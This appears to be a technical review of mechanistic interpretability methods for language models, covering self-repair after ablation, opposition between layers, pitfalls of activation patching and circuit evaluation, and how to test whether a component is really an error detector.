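*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls this "anti-erasure" and traces much of it to small groups of neurons. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of the cases examined, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one ablated head's contribution. But the neurons varied from prompt to prompt, so there was no fixed set of repair neurons to disable.

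They measured repair by comparing a head's direct effect on a logit with what happens when someone removes the head:

*self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect*

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found repair on ordinary text in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. It varied greatly from token to token and was usually incomplete, though sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

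Part of the compensation comes from a rescaling step. Before applying the output matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that grows with the stream's norm. Removing a head usually reduces the norm, so *S* falls and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the ablation makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

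Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They treat the figure as a rough guide because the ratios behind it often took extreme values, which they had to cap. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, *S* fell in about 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and in all cases when they replaced it with zeros. Holding *S* at its original value during an ablation removes this source of repair.

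These studies measured direct effects on the next word. An error sensor probably acts through later layers, so the 70% and 30% figures may not apply to it.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Later layers also oppose earlier ones when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average, and GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern.

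How strongly a layer opposes the previous layer depends on what the previous layer adds. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up to twice its normal size, the next layer opposed it more, roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing vector, which would restore some of what the ablation took away. They caution that the ablation puts the network in an unnatural state and that this restoring effect may have a separate cause.

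The cancellation is also selective. They estimated how a layer would respond to a small nudge along each of the most prominent directions in the previous layer's output. The response was about −1 times the nudge for many directions, which cancels it, and about +0.5 times the nudge for others, which reinforces it. They suggest, but did not test, that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes those that don't fit.

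"Correct" in the paper's title refers to the next layer opposing a component's output. This opposition occurs on almost every token, in text with and without mistakes, so it isn't evidence of an error detector. It does affect how to interpret an ablation, because removing a component can also remove the next layer's opposition to it.

### Varying the strength of an ablation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general. On this account, ablating a component mostly exposes others that were already counteracting it, and seldom activates a backup.

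They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters factual statements to judge true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried just over half of the verdict. They set each core neuron's activity to

*a(λ) = m + λ(a − m)*

where *a* is its normal activity on the statement and *m* is the midpoint between that and its activity on the partner. At a dose of *λ* = 1, nothing changes. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value from the partner, which points to the wrong verdict.

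An ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so *m* = 2. Setting the activity to zero gives a dose of (0 − 2)/(3 − 2) = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement, the dose is (0 − 2)/(1 − 2) = +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Zero ablation therefore pushes the verdict away from the right answer on the true statement and toward it on the false one.

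At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other neurons contributed to the correct verdict. The table uses invented numbers to show why intermediate doses matter.

| Dose *λ* | Component that always opposes the core | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | +1.0 |

The two components differ at half strength, where the opponent's contribution has already risen by 0.5 and the backup's hasn't changed. Someone who compares only the first and last rows could miss this and call both components backups, because both columns rise by 1.

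In the experiment, the contributions mostly followed straight lines:

*contribution = baseline + γλ*

Of 81 neurons and similar directions, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which worked against the core, and positive for the other 16, which passed its signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. One Gemma neuron, which promotes words such as "wrong", contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict in the intact model and +1.1 at a dose of −1. Its contribution became positive because the core pushed towards the wrong answer at that dose and the neuron still opposed the core.

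A straight line isn't conclusive, because a backup that grew in proportion to the missing signal would also produce one, starting from zero. Each component's contribution in the intact model therefore matters as much as the shape of the line. The clearest examples, like the Gemma neuron, already counteracted the verdict in the intact model. Many of the weaker ones in Llama contributed almost nothing until the researchers changed the core, so they may have been recruited gradually.

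The study also covers only one task, with the verdict read from a single token, and the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the altered heads. That supports their explanation of the well-known backup heads, but the explanation doesn't cover the other three. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. This is compatible with the much higher figure of 30%, because giving a neuron its value from a similar statement needn't shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

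### What a fall of a quarter could mean

When McKenzie and colleagues removed 26 features from Llama, restarts fell by about a quarter. Redundant detectors may have remained, later layers may have compensated, or the set of features may have been incomplete. The set may also have been wrong, affecting only how readily Llama writes "Wait".

Removing a second set of components would help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose removing set S reduces the restart rate from 8% to 6%, and researchers then try removing a candidate set T.

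| What T does | Restart rate without T | Restart rate without S and T |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the same problem as S | Close to 8% | Far below 6% |
| Makes a separate contribution as large as S's | 6% | About 4.5% |
| Only opposes S | Above 8% | About 6% |
| Passes on the whole of S's signal | 6% or lower | The same as without T alone |

The 4.5% figure comes from assuming that the contributions add in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a restart divided by the chance of no restart. Going from 8% to 6% lowers the log-odds by 0.31. Lowering them by another 0.31 gives 4.5%, whereas subtracting another 2 percentage points would give 4%. Small departures from addition in percentage points are therefore not evidence of an interaction.

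The third row shows why removing T alone is important. An opponent produces a positive interaction, just as a redundant detector does. In the example with contributions of 1 and −0.7, removing the first component lowers the logit by 0.3, removing the second raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7, although neither component can replace the other.

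Checking whether S is the wrong set of components requires a different test. Researchers could amplify S while the model continues matched solutions with and without an error. If "Wait" becomes more likely by the same amount in both, S probably belongs to the output stage or affects the model's general tendency to restart. Researchers could also use the matched solutions to measure S's activity after an error and after a correct step, then move S gradually from the first value to the second and record what the suspected compensators contribute at each level.

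These measurements should compare the logit of "Wait" at a fixed point in identical text. Counting restarts per response could hide a delay, because a model that doesn't restart at the first opportunity may restart at the next. A fixed point also lets researchers test for compensation directly. They can remove S while holding the suspected compensators and the rescaling factor at their values from the intact run. They shouldn't freeze every later layer, because a sensor may need some of them to affect the output at all. If the logit falls much further than it did without freezing, compensation was hiding part of the effect. If it falls by the same amount, those components weren't compensating, and researchers have to look elsewhere for the other three quarters.

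## What a successful patch does not prove

When a patch changes a model's answer, it shows that the patched activity can change the answer in that run. Researchers usually want to conclude more, such as that the model normally works this way, or that the component deserves a name like "error detector". Those conclusions can be wrong even when the patch is sound.

### Patching one head at a time

Kadu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two attention heads, A and B, where A's output feeds into B. Suppose a researcher patches B and the logit difference rises by 0.5. Patching one head at a time generally can't show whether B would still add 0.5 if A's output changed.

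To see why, summarise the heads' outputs as two numbers, *a* and *b*. In the original run both are 0, and B normally responds to A with *b = a/2*. Here are two possible rules for the logit of "Wait":

*rule 1: a + b*

*rule 2: a + b + a(b − a/2)*

If the researcher patches only A, then B recomputes its output, so *b = a/2* and the extra term in rule 2 is zero. If the researcher patches only B, A stays at 0 and the extra term is also zero. No single-head patch can distinguish the rules, however many prompts the researcher tries. The rules give different results when the researcher sets both heads at once. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, for example, rule 1 gives 5 and rule 2 gives 9.

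Kadu and colleagues call the internal states that an experiment can produce its reachable set. Two explanations that agree on every reachable state fit the results equally well. If the true rule could be any cubic polynomial and the heads respond linearly, the rule for two heads has 10 coefficients, and single-head patches supply 7 constraints, which leaves 30% of the coefficients undetermined. For five heads, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

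Connections in real models aren't exactly linear, so patching a single layer only partly hides the differences between rules. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in three models. Single-layer patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic rules, but in 171 of the runs, the interaction they had predicted was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both layers.

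The remedy is to run the two missing conditions and calculate

*T = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)*

where *Y* is the output measure and the experimenter holds B fixed while changing only A. If B's effect doesn't depend on A, *T* is zero. In the example, rule 1 gives 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0 and rule 2 gives 9 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 6.

When A was an S-Inhibition Head and B was a Name Mover in GPT-2's name circuit, *T* was only 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect in the median run. The single-head results therefore carried over well on average, although individual states could differ by more. The experimenters set the Name Mover's output themselves, so the test doesn't measure the main link between the two heads, which is how the S-Inhibition Head changes what the Name Mover writes.

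*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) proves that the effect measured by an ordinary patch includes interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activity. In the same GPT-2 circuit, they made some components look unimportant and others look more important than they were.

Kadu and colleagues recommend six practices for reporting patching evidence:

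- Choose the rival explanations, and the way of summarising each component, before using the outputs to adjust either.
- Record the internal states that the interventions produce, as well as the outputs.
- Compare designs over the same range of intervention strengths.
- Test a fitted model on new combinations of interventions before trusting its error margins.
- To claim that an effect carries over, measure *T*, set the tolerance in advance and check the numerical noise.
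- Allow for prompts and heads that several results share when calculating uncertainty.

The advice about ranges comes from their own data. With unmatched ranges, joint patching seemed to constrain some interaction less well than single patching did in 105 of the 185 runs. Matching the ranges reduced the number of such runs to 9.

### Switching on an unused pathway

A patch can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units:

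*h = (x, 0, x)*, *output = 2h₂ + h₃*

The signal travels through *h₃*. The unit *h₁* varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and *h₂* is connected but is zero for every input. Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction halfway between *h₁* and *h₂*. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run with input 5. The patch produces this output without changing *h₃*, because patching along this direction turns part of the difference in *h₁* between the runs into a nonzero value of *h₂*.

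This can happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity can't affect the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that determines which name GPT-2's Name Movers copy. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means no preference remained.

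| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the Name Movers can't use to decide where to attend. Removing the disconnected part made little difference to the residual-stream direction's effect, but the MLP direction lost most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

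In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, *h₃* is the right answer, but part of that direction has no net effect on the output, because a change in *h₃* can cancel a change in *h₂*. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They therefore regard the supposed illusions as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They also point out that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything.

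The objection about *h₃* is correct, so losing the disconnected part doesn't prove an illusion. But the objection doesn't explain why patching one direction had a large effect when patching the whole MLP layer had none. Either the direction activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use, or the layer contains two signals that normally cancel. In both cases, the layer as a whole doesn't normally pass on the signal. The 4.2% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several components can share a signal even if none of them can reverse the answer alone.

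Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions produce internal states unlike those in ordinary runs. These differences are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but misleading if they activate a hidden pathway.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to create cases with a known answer. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", Liu and Chen ran the search for directions with three kinds of pathway that drive neurons outside their usual range. Between 81% and 100% of the search's successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathway. These patches were not unusually far from normal activity, and on this task they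 were often closer to it than patches that worked through the model's own mechanism.

Liu and Chen therefore check the later layers instead. They rerun the patch while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. In unmodified models, the effect disappeared for at most 0.8% of successful patches of the standard kinds. When they prevented the search from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, it disappeared for about 30% of successful patches on a grammar task. The check caught 80–94% of the planted cases in which neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neurons was unusual.

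The illusion is mainly a concern for directions that someone has optimised to change the output. A search for a direction that makes a model write "Wait" could find one that works through a pathway that no real mistake activates. The check would also be useful for Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, because they amplified the copied attention more than threefold.

### When the estimate of a patch is wrong

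Attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect, fails when later layers respond nonlinearly. With a gradient of 0.5 and a change in activity of *δ* = 2, the estimated effect is 1. If the later layers are close to saturation, the gradient shrinks as the activity rises. Zhang and Wang add a term for this:

*corrected effect = gradient × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²*

With a curvature of −0.4, the correction is −0.8 and the estimated effect falls to 0.2. For a component with many dimensions, the curvature is a large matrix of second derivatives, but the calculation requires only its effect along *δ*, which one extra backward pass computes.

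The curvature has to include all the later layers. Some previous corrections used only the curvature at the component itself, which was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network (*r* = 0.04).

One correction can overshoot when the change is large, so Zhang and Wang also divided the patch into several smaller steps. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

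| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works very well for some tasks and barely helps with others. In Pythia, a single step more than doubled the error. A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is a warning sign. On Pythia, flagging estimates where the correction was more than 0.3 times the original estimate caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, although most of the flagged estimates were not that bad.

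These errors can hide a relevant component. One of GPT-2's Duplicate Token Heads had the seventh-largest effect when Zhang and Wang patched it directly, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A researcher who tested only the top 20 in that ranking would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

### Locating a decision without being able to change it

Even when researchers locate a component accurately, it may give them little control over the model's output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied mistakes in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then does the rest of the calculation correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a matrix determinant as 323 instead of 83 because of a single minus sign.

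Researchers replayed five models' written solutions to determinant and integral problems and used the logit lens to see which sign each layer favoured. In 70–100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the preference for the written sign peaked in the last quarter of the network. The preference for correct signs usually peaked just as late. The researchers then subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream at the late layers that contributed most.

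On the integrals, this changed 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B and 69 of 91 in Mistral-Small, but only 4 of 108 in Phi-4. A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 across all the models and both tasks. Phi-4's decision was located at least as sharply as the other models', and every error on the integrals peaked late. But about 15 of its layers contributed to the sign, and on determinants the written sign typically led by 17.8 logits. Removing the contributions of the top 15 layers reduced that lead by only 1.34 logits.

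In Qwen, two late layers pushed towards minus even when the right answer was plus, and a layer between them, which Agarwal and colleagues call a "rescue layer", pushed towards plus. The steering wasn't applied to this layer, so it could have reduced the steering's effect, as compensating components do in other ablation studies. The layer pushed hardest when Qwen was writing plus, so it could be reinforcing a choice that earlier layers had made rather than checking the sign.

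The most useful part of the study for research on self-correction is a control in which Agarwal and colleagues applied the same steering to both correct and wrong signs. The table shows how often the sign changed on the determinant problems.

| Sign the model had written | Gemma-3-27B | Mistral-Small | Phi-4 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong minus | 39% | 34% | 3% | 35% | 28% |
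| Correct minus | 59% | 63% | 1% | 95% | 42% |
| Wrong plus | 2% | 55% | 3% | 43% | 0% |
| Correct plus | 10% | 79% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

In every model it affected, the steering removed correct minus signs (second row) even more readily than wrong ones (top row), so the direction does not specifically repair errors, though it could appear to if only the top row were tested. In Gemma and Qwen, the direction mostly encodes "minus". In Mistral, the steering changed the sign in all four groups, so it wasn't specific to minus. Agarwal and colleagues found no direction that separates wrong minus signs from correct ones, but they leave open whether one exists.

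### Scores that favour the worse circuit

Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and comparing its output with the full model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that this score can favour the worse of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size and called one better if it gave the same answers as the full model on more new prompts. (For a task about comparing years, they counted correct answers instead.)

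One study tested circuits that four automated methods had found in pretrained language models. When the replacement activity came from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss was one or two percentage points of agreement, but it could be much larger when the replacement was zeros. In models with a known mechanism, some worse circuits scored higher than the circuit that implements that mechanism.

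Geng and colleagues think the ablation is part of the cause. The components in the circuit still run, but on inputs they would never normally receive, so a circuit can score well by handling those inputs well. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original activity outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, including on prompts they had not used to choose what to restore. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it would help to know how often the same procedure reverses correct rankings.

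Judging a circuit's quality by its answers has limits, because two circuits can give the same answers by different computations. Quality was also measured with the rest of the model ablated, so even the better circuit ran on unusual inputs. The arithmetic circuits passed a demanding test by reproducing almost all of a model's preference for "valid" or "invalid", but other circuits might also have passed it.

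### Choosing a name for a component

A component that has passed all these checks, is active after mistakes, and makes the model write "Wait" when amplified might still not be an error detector. Mistakes are more common on hard problems, often contain unexpected words, and often come before a change of direction. A component that tracks difficulty, surprise or an upcoming change of direction would therefore behave the same way in most experiments.

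McKenzie and colleagues had to rename their "off-topic detectors" for a related reason. Some of the features responded in the opposite direction. To justify a name, researchers need inputs for which rival explanations make different predictions. The table gives examples for simple arithmetic, with the activity each kind of component should show at the end of the text.

| Text | Error | Difficulty | Surprise | Change of discourse |
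|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16 | High | Low | High | High |
| 4,817 × 362 = (no answer yet) | Low | High | Low | Low |
| 5 + 8 = XIII | Low | Low | High | Low |
| 5 + 8 = 16, after many copies of the same line | High | Low | Low | Low |
| 5 + 8 = 13. Another way to see this is | Low | Low | Low | High |

Researchers can't use the first line to tell an error detector from a component that tracks surprise or a change of discourse, yet they use this kind of input most often. The Roman numeral is correct but unexpected. Repetition makes the wrong sum predictable and makes another copy of the line more likely than a change of direction. Researchers would need many examples of each kind and should check the labels by measurement, for instance by calculating the probability the model assigns to each ending.

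Real components may respond to more than one of these properties. Testing the properties in every combination, as Agarwal and colleagues did by crossing right and wrong with plus and minus, shows how much each one contributes. The same design works for interventions, such as amplifying the component after both right and wrong sums.

The difference between error and surprise matters most when a model checks its own work. Errors planted by an experimenter are usually unexpected, so a component that tracks surprise would detect them. But when a model always writes its most probable next word, its own errors are seldom surprising. The component would therefore look like an excellent error detector in experiments with planted errors, yet miss many of the model's own.
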